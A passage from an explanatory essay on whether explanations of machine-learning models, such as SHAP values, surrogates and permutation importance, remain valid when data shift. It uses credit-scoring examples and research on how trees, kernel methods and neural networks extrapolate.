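# Can explanations of a model be validated for inputs outside its training data when the data change over time?

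## What does it mean to validate an explanation, and what changes when the data shift?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs, such as the details of a loan application, into a prediction, such as the chance that the borrower will default. Its rules come from past examples rather than from a programmer, and in most modern models they are too intricate for anyone to read. An explanation is a simpler account of what the model does with its inputs, and validating an explanation means checking that it is accurate. People normally check it on data they already have, then use the model on inputs that arrive later.

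Explanations carry legal weight in lending. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses a loan to give specific reasons, as Li (2026) notes in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. If the lender's model is opaque, those reasons have to come from an explanation of it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI, defines validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including how reliable it is and what its limits are. The guidance places interpretability measures under a model's "conceptual soundness" and treats comparing predictions with real-world outcomes as a separate exercise. This separation is sensible because a bank can understand exactly what its model does and still find that the model is wrong about borrowers.

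### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. The most common method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with the model's average prediction, which is the best guess at its output before any of an applicant's details are known. The details are then revealed one at a time, and each detail's contribution is the change it makes to the guess, averaged over every possible order. The contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) calls this property efficiency.

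Li uses an invented credit score: 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation. With the features independent and spread evenly over Li's ranges, the average score is 739.5. An applicant with a history of 10, 2 inquiries, 6 delinquencies and a utilisation of 0.9 scores 731. The Shapley values are −37.5 for history, +45 for inquiries, +24 for delinquencies and −40 for utilisation. They sum to −8.5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. That average comes from the reference data, the sample of inputs used as the baseline for an explanation. If average utilisation in that sample were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the Shapley value for utilisation would change from −40 to −20, even though the formula and the applicant stayed the same.

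A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the predictions of the model being explained. For example, a decision tree with three questions might reproduce nearly all of a bank's approvals. Some surrogates are local, meaning they imitate the model only for applicants similar to a given one.

An account of internal mechanisms describes the computation inside the model. For example, it might describe a group of units in a neural network that compares the monthly instalment with income and lowers the score when the ratio is high. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce such accounts by reverse-engineering networks. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most studies of such circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.

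A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce its output. A probe on a credit model might predict whether an applicant is self-employed, even if the application form has no question about it.

### What shifts when data shift

The European Central Bank raised interest rates in June 2026 for the first time in three years (Euronews, *ECB raises interest rates for the first time in three years*, 2026), and raised them again to 2.5% in September (Euronews, *ECB raises rates to 2.5% as energy costs bite*, 2026). If a bank had trained a model to predict defaults in spring 2026, using two years of monthly records of variable-rate mortgages, those records would not show how households cope when the central bank raises rates.

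The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the bank's records. Its support is the region of input space where it can produce inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. A prediction for an input outside the support is an extrapolation.

After the rate rise, the data can change in two ways. Instalments may take a larger share of income across the bank's customers, while households with the same features default as often as such households did before. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes does not. Households with the same income, instalment and payment history may instead start to default more often, perhaps because energy bills have used up their savings. This is concept shift, or concept drift when it happens over time. Which label fits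 depends partly on what the bank records, so the same event could count as covariate shift if energy bills were among the model's features. Mougan and colleagues observe that in practice several kinds of shift occur together and are hard to disentangle.

An input can lie outside the training data even if each of its values appears there. Suppose the bank's lending rules kept instalments below 40% of income throughout the training period. A household with an income of €2,000 a month was paying €780, and after the rate rise it pays €825. The training data contain many households with that income and many with that instalment, but none with both, because the instalment would be 41% of income. The household is now outside the support, but checking each feature against its usual range would not reveal this. Mougan and colleagues construct a milder case, in which two features are independent in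 the training data and correlated in the new data. Each feature's own distribution stays the same, so statistical tests of one feature at a time do not detect the change.

Nearly every input counts as new under one geometric definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction an extrapolation whenever the input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training points. They extracted numerical features from images in three standard collections and kept a random few. With 10 features, between 81% and 95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, only 0% to 22% did. Yet the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and image models do well on such tests. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether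 an input lies outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will perform on it. The support is therefore a more useful boundary than the hull, although nobody can observe it directly.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that the bank's explanation "still holds" after the rate rise could mean any of these:

- The explanation is true of the model at this input. An attribution for the household paying €825 might name the instalment as the main reason for its high risk score. The bank can lower the instalment in the record, run the model again and see whether the score falls. This takes query access, the ability to run the model on inputs of one's choosing.
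- An explanation made on old inputs transfers to new ones. The three-question tree from the spring might still reproduce the model's decisions in the autumn. Testing this takes query access and the autumn's inputs. It does not take outcomes, so the bank can compare the tree with the model on the day the records arrive.
- The model's prediction is right. This takes outcomes, which for a mortgage may be a year or more away, or else outside knowledge, such as a good reason to think that the relation between features and default has not changed. Until the outcomes come in, monitoring can follow only the inputs, the predictions and the explanations.

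Fidelity here means how well an explanation matches what the model does, which many papers call faithfulness. Li uses the same words for how well an explanation matches the true relation in the data, but one of Li's own experiments shows why the two meanings should be kept separate. Li trained several kinds of model on 10,000 simulated scores from the formula above. All had low error, yet their SHAP values differed. Utilisation has slightly more influence on average than delinquencies in the true formula (25 points against 24), but it had less in a convolutional network (22.6 against 25.4). Each set of SHAP values may describe its own model well, but they cannot all be good descriptions of how the score works.

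An explanation can stop matching a model on new data even if neither has changed. Any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, so how well the two agree depends on how often those inputs occur. Suppose the tree matches the model on 99% of the spring records and is wrong about the remaining 1%, which are all the households that pay more than 38% of their income. If rising rates push that group to 20% of the autumn records, agreement drops to 80%. Li proves a general version for an explanation whose average error on the old data exceeds the truth's by at most ε. If this extra error averages at least δ within some region, then moving a share λ of the data into that region makes the overall extra error at least λδ − ε. The same bound holds when the explanation is compared with a model instead of the truth. The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists, but the next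 real shift may not be harmful. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar effect in a controlled test on a small neural network, where an explainer fitted to the old inputs became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from them.

Correctness is the hardest of the three to establish early. Mougan and colleagues cite results showing that reliably estimating a model's performance on shifted data requires either outcomes for that data or assumptions about the kind of shift.

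### Why running the model on invented inputs does not settle the matter

One could object that there is no need to wait until autumn to test an explanation. A fixed model is a fixed function, so anyone with query access can run it today on any input, including invented households that pay 41% or 60% of their income.

A model can have too many possible inputs to check them all. A model with 20 features, each divided into 10 levels, has 10^20 possible combinations. Checking them at a billion queries a second would take more than 3,000 years, and a training set of a million loans contains at most one in every hundred trillion of them. Software testers use a less demanding measure, combinatorial coverage, which *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* applies to machine learning.

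That paper (2023) defines the measure as the share of valid value combinations of a given size that appear in a dataset. A modest sample could cover all 19,000 combinations for pairs of features, but there are 1.14 million for triples. Even full coverage of pairs gives no assurance about a model whose output depends on five or six features at once.

Most of the 10^20 combinations will never occur, but the bank doesn't know in advance which ones will, so the tester has to guess which to test. The job becomes much easier once new data arrive, because a measure like the one used in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) can identify the value combinations present in one dataset and absent from another.

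The guess also affects what the test result means, because fidelity over many inputs is an average, and the guess determines how the inputs are weighted. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a region around an input together with a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. The explanation's error is the probability that the simple classifier and the model disagree on a point drawn from the data distribution, given that the point falls in the region. If the distribution changes, the error can change even when the model, the region and the simple classifier stay the same.

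Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also work out how much data an outside auditor needs when given only sampled cases with their predictions and explanations. In the worst case, the amount grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the data in the smallest region. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and a linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong on at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. An auditor who can also query the model is better off because they can create points inside the region, but they still have to decide which of those points deserve weight.

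The count of 10^20 is also a worst case. Checking a model that simply adds up separate effects takes far fewer queries, and someone who can inspect the model's internals may be able to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. But query access alone can't guarantee that the model is additive or establish how it behaves across a whole range of inputs.

### Stable explanations and changing models

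Stability, the similarity of explanations over time or between inputs, is easy to measure, but it does not imply fidelity. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, points out that the same features can keep appearing in an explanation while having little influence on the model's output. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of stability, including stability under small changes to an input, over time, across model updates and under a shift in the population. A useless explainer that gave every household the same ranking of features would be perfectly stable in all four senses. A faithful explanation should sometimes change. If instalments start to drive the model's predictions in the autumn, an attribution that has not changed since spring is wrong.

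Stability also doesn't show that the predictions are right. Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, studied peer-to-peer loans from 2017 to 2021. Total borrowing and account age were the most important predictors of default before and during the Covid-19 crisis. But defaults on short loans were much harder to predict than defaults on long ones, particularly during the crisis. Rau and Shuaib attribute this to high repayments relative to income, which left borrowers with short loans exposed to income shocks that nobody could foresee when the loan began.

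So far the bank's model has stayed fixed while the data changed. An attribution that was true of the model at a particular input, against particular reference data, remains true, but whether it holds for other inputs is an open question. Many lenders also retrain their models, which changes the function being explained. Ozechi separates the effect of changing data from that of retraining by running one fraud detector unchanged through four later periods, alongside others retrained on each period's data. Ozechi concludes that an explanation is specific to the model that produced it, because the old explanations kept much of their relevance to the retrained models but were consistently less faithful than fresh ones.

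Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, describe how this can affect a borrower. A bank refuses a loan and explains that it would have approved the application if the applicant's income had been $10,000 higher. The applicant spends a year raising their income by that amount and applies again. In the meantime the bank has retrained its model, and the new model refuses them too, even though the explanation was true of the old one. Ferrario and Loi propose that lenders keep a history of the explanations they have given and use it when they retrain. They also discuss an earlier suggestion that lenders treat such advice as binding for a set period, even if the model changes.

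## What does a model do beyond the range of values it was trained on?

Suppose all the available records follow the rule y = 2x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a new input has x = 15. A linear regression fitted to the records predicts 30, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts about 20. Both fit the records almost perfectly. The regression is right if the true relation stays linear beyond x = 10, and the forest is right if it levels off at 20. The records can't show which model is right, because both relations would have produced exactly the same records.

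A model still has to return some number at x = 15, and the learning method determines that number because the data don't.

### How different models continue

A decision tree divides the inputs at thresholds, such as x = 9.6, and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each part. Above the highest threshold for x, the prediction stays constant however large x becomes. In *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, Numata and Tanaka (2020) fitted several methods to the same straight-line data and found this behaviour in a random forest, while linear regression continued the trend. Requiring that the prediction never fall as x rises would not prevent the flat prediction, because a constant value meets that requirement.

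Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small trees and are popular for tabular data such as loan records, have the same limitation. The exception is a tree with a small linear regression in each final branch, as März and Rasul (2024) note in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*. LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, offers such trees as an option, but as of version 4.6.0 it does not provide SHAP values for them. An analyst who uses these trees to continue a trend therefore cannot use LightGBM's built-in version of SHAP, the most common explanation method.

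Trees treat unusual combinations of values in a similar way. A tree groups the household with an income of €2,000 and an instalment of €825 with the training households on the same side of every threshold. It then predicts their average outcome, although none of them paid more than 40% of their income.

Kernel methods make predictions from similarity to the training points. With the common Gaussian kernel, the prediction of support vector regression has the form

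f(x) = Σ αₙ exp(−γ‖x − xₙ‖²) + β,

where the xₙ are training inputs and the method learns the weights αₙ and the constant β. Each training point adds a bump that fades with distance, and far from all of them only β is left. If γ = 1, the bump centred on x = 10 has shrunk at x = 15 to about one part in 70 billion of its height. A Gaussian process with the same kernel returns to its prior mean, the value the analyst assumed before seeing any data. Its error bars widen on the way, but only to the width that the analyst also assumed in advance. If the baseline is the average outcome in the example, the prediction goes back to 10, which is wrong whether the true curve levels off or keeps rising.

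An additive spline model gives each feature its own smooth curve, built from polynomial pieces, and sums the curves. Beyond the last piece, each curve follows a boundary rule, so two splines can be identical between 0 and 10 but give different predictions beyond 10. A natural cubic spline continues in a straight line and predicts 30, whereas a spline that holds its final value predicts 20.

### Neural networks

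Simple neural networks are most commonly built from ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so it must eventually become linear as an input moves away from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how fast this happens. For a point tv along any direction v from the origin, the change in the prediction over a further step of length h approaches β_v × h as t grows, where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. Getting within ε of that slope requires a t of order 1/ε.

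The theorem assumes a two-layer network trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling and learns in infinitely small steps. Real networks do not meet these conditions, but Xu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths and widths. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, the lines explained more than 99% of the variation.

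A straight continuation can still have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, a network recovers a linear rule given enough data if the support of the training data extends from the origin in every direction. Data with x between 0 and 10 don't meet this condition because they include no negative values. The network may well predict something near 30 at x = 15, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Subtracting the averages from x and y first, as practitioners often do, moves the origin to the middle of the data and satisfies the condition. Centring does not help when a feature never varies. If all of a bank's records came from a period with a single central-bank rate, centring them would add no information about other rates.

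How a network continues beyond its training range depends on its activation function. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted y = x² between −3 and 3 with three kinds of network, all of which matched the curve almost exactly within that range. Outside it, the ReLU network continued roughly along its last slope, while a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, rose in a straight line on both sides. At x = 200, the GELU network returned about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

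Networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, often behave more like a kernel method. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards the best single guess that could be made without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the share of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed internal constants dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

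Rocha and colleagues argue that the two patterns occur in different settings. Straight-line growth is typical of networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs, while bounded outputs and internal normalisation push a network's output towards a constant. They add that the constant may be more dangerous because it looks plausible. A bank would probably notice an absurd risk score, but might not notice that an unusual application had received the average score.

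### What an explanation would show

An effect plot shows how a model's prediction changes as one feature varies. In the y = 2x example, the plots for all these models are nearly identical between 0 and 10, so an analyst who plots only the training range will see little difference. At x = 15, the models' predictions and explanations differ. The Shapley values below use the training data as the reference data, so the average prediction is 10.

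| Model | Prediction at x = 15 | Shapley value of x | Change if x rises to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, or a spline that continues straight | 30 | +20 | +2 |
| Tree ensemble, or a spline that holds its last value | about 20 | about +10 | 0 |
| Narrow Gaussian kernel with a baseline of 10 | about 10 | about 0 | about 0 |

Each entry in the table is true of its own model, and anyone who can query the model can confirm it today. But the table doesn't show whether x has an effect beyond 10. The attribution of +20 comes from the assumption, built into the regression, that the line continues. The forest's effect plot is flat beyond 10 because the forest has no thresholds there. Someone who took the flat part as evidence that y levels off would be mistaking a property of the algorithm for a fact about the world.

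The middle row also shows how a Shapley value can mislead. The forest's Shapley value for x is +10, yet lowering x from 15 to 11 would leave the prediction unchanged. Both results are correct, because the Shapley value compares the prediction with the average prediction, while the last column compares it with the prediction for a nearby input. A borrower who relied on the attribution alone could therefore make a change that has no effect on the prediction.

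### Why networks extrapolate poorly

One explanation, which applies to every learning method, is that the training records may not show which process produced them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) considers two processes that differ by a typical amount ε within the training range, observed through n records with random noise of size σ. It proves that no test on those records can identify the right process with a probability above Φ(√n × ε / 2σ) in both cases, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 records, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 1, the limit is 52%. If the processes agree exactly up to x = 10, as the straight line and the levelling curve do, the limit is 50% for any number of records.

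What an analyst adds to the data can therefore matter more than how well the model fits them. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on y = sin(x) over one full wave and tested it on the next. With x as its input, the network had an average error of 0.3% within the training range and 155.9% outside it. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The second network's task was easy because its inputs contained the answer, but the errors within the training range still did not show which network would fail outside it.

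They found the same pattern in real data on planets outside the solar system. The models predicted a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass, after training only on planets closer to their stars than half the distance between the Earth and the Sun. On more distant planets, a network had an error of 79.0%. A linear regression on the logarithms of the inputs, which matches the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so good features didn't help much when the model couldn't extend the linear relationship beyond its training range.

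Rocha and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its internal form matches the process behind the data. A ReLU network can represent y = |x| exactly, and it extrapolates that function almost without error if its training data include the corner. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them does not learn where the other forty-seven are. The claim is convincing as a condition for exact answers but too strict as a condition for useful ones. Rocha and colleagues themselves note that a sigmoid network can stay close to a function that levels off without having learned anything about the region outside its training data.

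Using suitable units in a network doesn't guarantee accurate predictions outside the training range either. In another of their experiments, on a function built from a sine wave, networks of sine units fitted the training data far better than ReLU networks but still had errors of 1.10 to 1.31 at unseen distances, compared with 2.33 for ReLU. A program that searched through possible formulas recovered the function exactly, but only when the researchers had allowed it to use sine.

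Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, attribute poor extrapolation to the uniformity of standard networks, which combine many copies of the same kind of function. They prove that the outputs of networks with sigmoid or tanh units approach a constant exponentially fast as an input moves away from the training interval. Their remedy, which combines subnetworks of different depths, cut the squared error on a sine wave from 1.172 to 0.082 but raised it on a tanh curve from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the gain almost disappeared in the longest forecasts. These mixed results would be expected if each design favours some ways of continuing a pattern beyond the training data over others.

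Models have trouble with new kinds of input as well as with larger values. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4. Its internal features separated those digits cleanly but left 5 to 9 mixed together. The proposed reason is that the new digits vary in directions in which the training examples do not.

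### Models that are equally accurate

The competing models discussed so far come from different families. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a single training procedure can also produce competing models. They call a procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

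Epidemic models that fit the same early case counts can predict different outcomes. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow by 10% a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.35 and D = 4, but the first epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 51%.

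D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on corrupted ones. The 270 transformers discussed later also have the same training accuracy but follow different rules.

More recent results are consistent with this. Aguilar and colleagues trained five networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. On images from those hospitals, the networks scored about 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On images from another hospital, which used a different staining process, the average fell to 0.754 and the scores varied widely. After the researchers converted all the images to a common stain, the average rose to 0.984 and the variation shrank about sixtyfold.

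An explanation may therefore describe behavior that the model learned by chance. If 50 networks fit past data equally well but respond differently to corrupted images, an accurate explanation of one may not apply to the other 49. The usual test scores don't show which of the 50 the bank has deployed.

### What disagreement reveals

Comparing such models is an easy check that requires no outcome data. If two models give different predictions for the same household, at least one is wrong, and the past data do not show which. The gap between the predictions of 20 and 30 at x = 15 is a useful warning of this kind.

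Agreement among models is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. A random forest might contain 500 trees that all predict about 20 at x = 15, because each tree's prediction stays constant beyond its training range. The ReLU networks of Rocha and colleagues failed in a similar way on the function 1/r². At distances beyond the training data, their average error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 0.09 times that, since every network continued in a straight line in much the same direction.

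The spread among models' predictions often grows outside the training data, but too slowly to keep up with the error. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained 100 networks on random subsets of points from y = x² between 0 and 1. They drew error bars around the middle 68% of the predictions. The bars widened quickly beyond 1 but contained the true curve only up to about x = 1.25.

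Disagreement between networks can also stop indicating which predictions are worst. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test of five networks that predict the result of an action. Close to the training data, error tended to be higher where the networks disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.678. In situations produced by random behaviour, there was almost no correlation (0.027).

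*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why disagreement among networks does not measure how much the data leave uncertain. When the training objective determines a single solution, longer training drives the disagreement to zero, even if the data leave the true answer uncertain. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the size the programmer chose for the random starting weights.

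A more informative comparison uses models that extrapolate differently, such as a tree ensemble, a linear model and a kernel method. In the y = 2x example, they would predict roughly 20, 30 and 10 at x = 15, and the spread would show how weakly the records constrain the prediction. But the models can also agree and all be wrong. If y had been 20 at every x from 0 to 10, all three would predict 20 at x = 15, even if the true curve began to rise at 11.

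## Why can an explanation that fits past data fail on new data?

Many explanation methods change some of a model's inputs and record how its predictions respond. The altered inputs often combine values that never occur together in the data, so the explanation depends partly on how the model extrapolates. Several explanations can also match the model equally well on past cases but disagree about other cases, so an explanation that fits past data can fail on new data.

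### Artificial inputs

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. For feature j it is

VI_j = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ^(π,j))) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where L is the error of a prediction and xᵢ^(π,j) is case i with its value of feature j replaced by another case's value. Partial dependence, a common kind of effect plot, gives every case the same value v of feature j and averages the predictions:

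PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ^(v,j)).

Both formulas ignore how feature j relates to the other features. Suppose one household earns €2,000 a month and pays a mortgage instalment of €780, while another earns €5,000 and pays €1,900. Both pay less than 40% of their income, as the bank's rules require. If the shuffle swaps their instalments, the first household pays 95% of its income, far more than any household in the bank's records. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

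Hooker and Mentch tested the consequences on simulated data in which the outcome was a sum of ten features with known weights. When the features were independent, the rankings from random forests, neural networks and linear regressions were all correct. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings from the forests and networks placed them above three others, although all five had a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking from linear regression stayed correct because a linear model applies the same weights everywhere.

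A smaller simulation shows what went wrong in the forests. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise. The feature x2 had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with x1, so the training data contained almost no cases with a low x1 and a high x2. Some trees treated this combination like other cases with a low x1, and others treated it like other cases with a high x2, so the forest's average prediction for such cases depended on both features. Shuffling x2 gave many cases rare combinations like this one, which made x2 appear important.

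That score correctly describes the forest, which responds to x2 in the empty corner. It does not mean that x2 affects the outcome, or that the forest relies much on x2 for cases like the past ones. But if the correlation later ends, real cases will fall in that corner, and x2 will affect the forest's predictions for them.

Explanations of text models have a similar problem. To measure how much a word matters, many methods replace it with a blank marker (a mask) and record how far the model's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a classifier trained on a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask, which never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on the random starting weights and the designer's settings.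 Suppose two such classifiers both give "superb" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the mask 50% and the other 90%. The word's importance is 45 percentage points in the first classifier and 5 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues accept that, for a single trained model, the reason the confidence fell is clear. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. As a remedy, they trained models on extra copies of each text with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

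Retraining also made the explanations look worse. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search found small sets of words that fully preserved an ordinary model's confidence. In the retrained models, the best sets it found left confidence about 15 points lower. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme, which makes the explanation look better than it is. However, retraining produces a different model, so it can't fix the explanations of one already in use.

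### Keeping the artificial inputs realistic

Another remedy keeps the model unchanged and makes the altered inputs more realistic. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose three designs in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The main one first uses ranks to convert each feature to a bell-curve scale. It then predicts the chosen feature from all the others, shuffles only the part this prediction misses, and converts the result back to the original scale. A household with a low income therefore keeps a fairly low instalment. Another design uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies that imitate how the features vary together. The third moves each case only to the edges of a narrow interval around its actual value.

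Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the first design produces cases with the same distribution as the originals if the features follow a Gaussian copula, which means that they are jointly normal after the conversion to bell curves. The bank's records don't meet this condition because they follow a rule that no instalment exceeds 40% of income, and a Gaussian copula has no hard boundaries unless the features are perfectly correlated. The restricted shuffle could therefore still create households that break the rule, although probably fewer.

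Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records, and the restriction made a large difference to the importance scores. With free shuffling, a zoning variable had the highest score, about 220. Its score fell to 0.72 with the first design but only to 54 with knockoffs, so two methods meant to avoid unrealistic inputs can still disagree widely. The problem was generally much smaller for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. On simulated data with known answers, one of the measures from the interval design was far from the correct values.

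Restricting the shuffle also has a drawback, which Hooker and Mentch call the compensation effect. In their ten-feature formula, a feature with a weight of 1 has an importance of 0.167 when all the features are independent. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct restricted importance of each of the first two features falls to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. The weights have not changed, but each feature now adds little information that the other doesn't already provide. If the correlation ended, each feature's importance would return to 0.167 without any change in the formula.

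In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) regard this underestimation as just as worrying as extrapolation. They consider a model that adds two strongly negatively correlated features with equal weights. The features nearly cancel out in the past data, so the predictions hardly vary. Any measure that divides up this variation will give both features an importance close to zero, even though changing either one alone would change the prediction. Their alternative adds up the effects of small changes along paths that stay close to the data. It avoids both problems in the region the data cover, but provides no information about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

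### Two versions of the Shapley value

SHAP also needs artificial inputs, or a substitute for them, because it has to guess the model's output while some of an applicant's details are still hidden. The marginal version fills in the hidden features from the reference data, whatever the known features are. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known features. If S is the set of known features, the two guesses are

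marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

They agree when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, but generally differ otherwise.

Suppose a model returns its first feature, f = x1. In all the past data, x2 equaled x1, and both averaged 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Features known so far | Marginal guess | Conditional guess |
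|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, revealing x1 raises the guess by 1 in either order, and revealing x2 never changes it, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). In the conditional version, whichever feature is revealed first raises the guess by 1, because its value also reveals the other's. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5).

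The marginal values show which inputs the model responds to. The conditional values show which features carry information about the prediction, given how the features have varied together. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for marginal values. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, even if they are correlated in the outside world.

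Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is the amount the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The marginal ranking is still the right one for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

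The conditional version did better in a second experiment, which aimed to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit within each group, so they recovered more of the 40 genes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats the two versions as different quantities and argues that neither is always preferable.

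Conditional values, unlike marginal values, depend on the correlation between the inputs, which may not hold in new data. If x1 and x2 are jointly normal with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the conditional values for the input (1, 1) are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2). They change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) when the correlation falls from 1 to 0.6, and to (1, 0) when it disappears. The marginal values stay at (1, 0).

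The input (1, −1) breaks the old pattern. Its conditional values based on the past data are (1.5, −0.5), because someone who saw only x2 = −1 would have expected a prediction of −1. An applicant who read these values as a description of the model would think that x2 had lowered their score, although the model ignores x2.

Marginal values have a different weakness, which is that they can look absurd as explanations of ordinary past cases. The model f = 11x1 − 10x2 gives the same predictions as f = x1 on all the past data, where the features are equal. For the input (1, 1), both models have conditional values of (0.5, 0.5), but the marginal values of f = 11x1 − 10x2 are (11, −10). Though absurd as an explanation of that case, these values show before the data change that the two models can differ greatly if x2 stops following x1. For the input (1, 0), f = x1 predicts 1 and f = 11x1 − 10x2 predicts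 11.

Something similar happened in Borgonovo and colleagues' regression on Boston house prices. House 63 had a predicted value of 6.0, yet SHAP gave its property-tax rate a contribution of 448. SHAP had used artificial versions of the house, including one with a predicted value of about −1,000. Borgonovo and colleagues call such SHAP values unreliable. They are unreliable as an account of house prices, but they also show that the regression could give extreme predictions if tax rates and the other features stopped moving together.

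Some relationships between features are safer to rely on than correlations. If a bank's model uses income, instalment and the ratio of the two, the ratio can still be calculated from the other two features when interest rates change. *RelShap* (2026) uses such known dependencies. In its example, one feature determines another, and half of the second feature's marginal credit moves to the first.

### The choice of reference data

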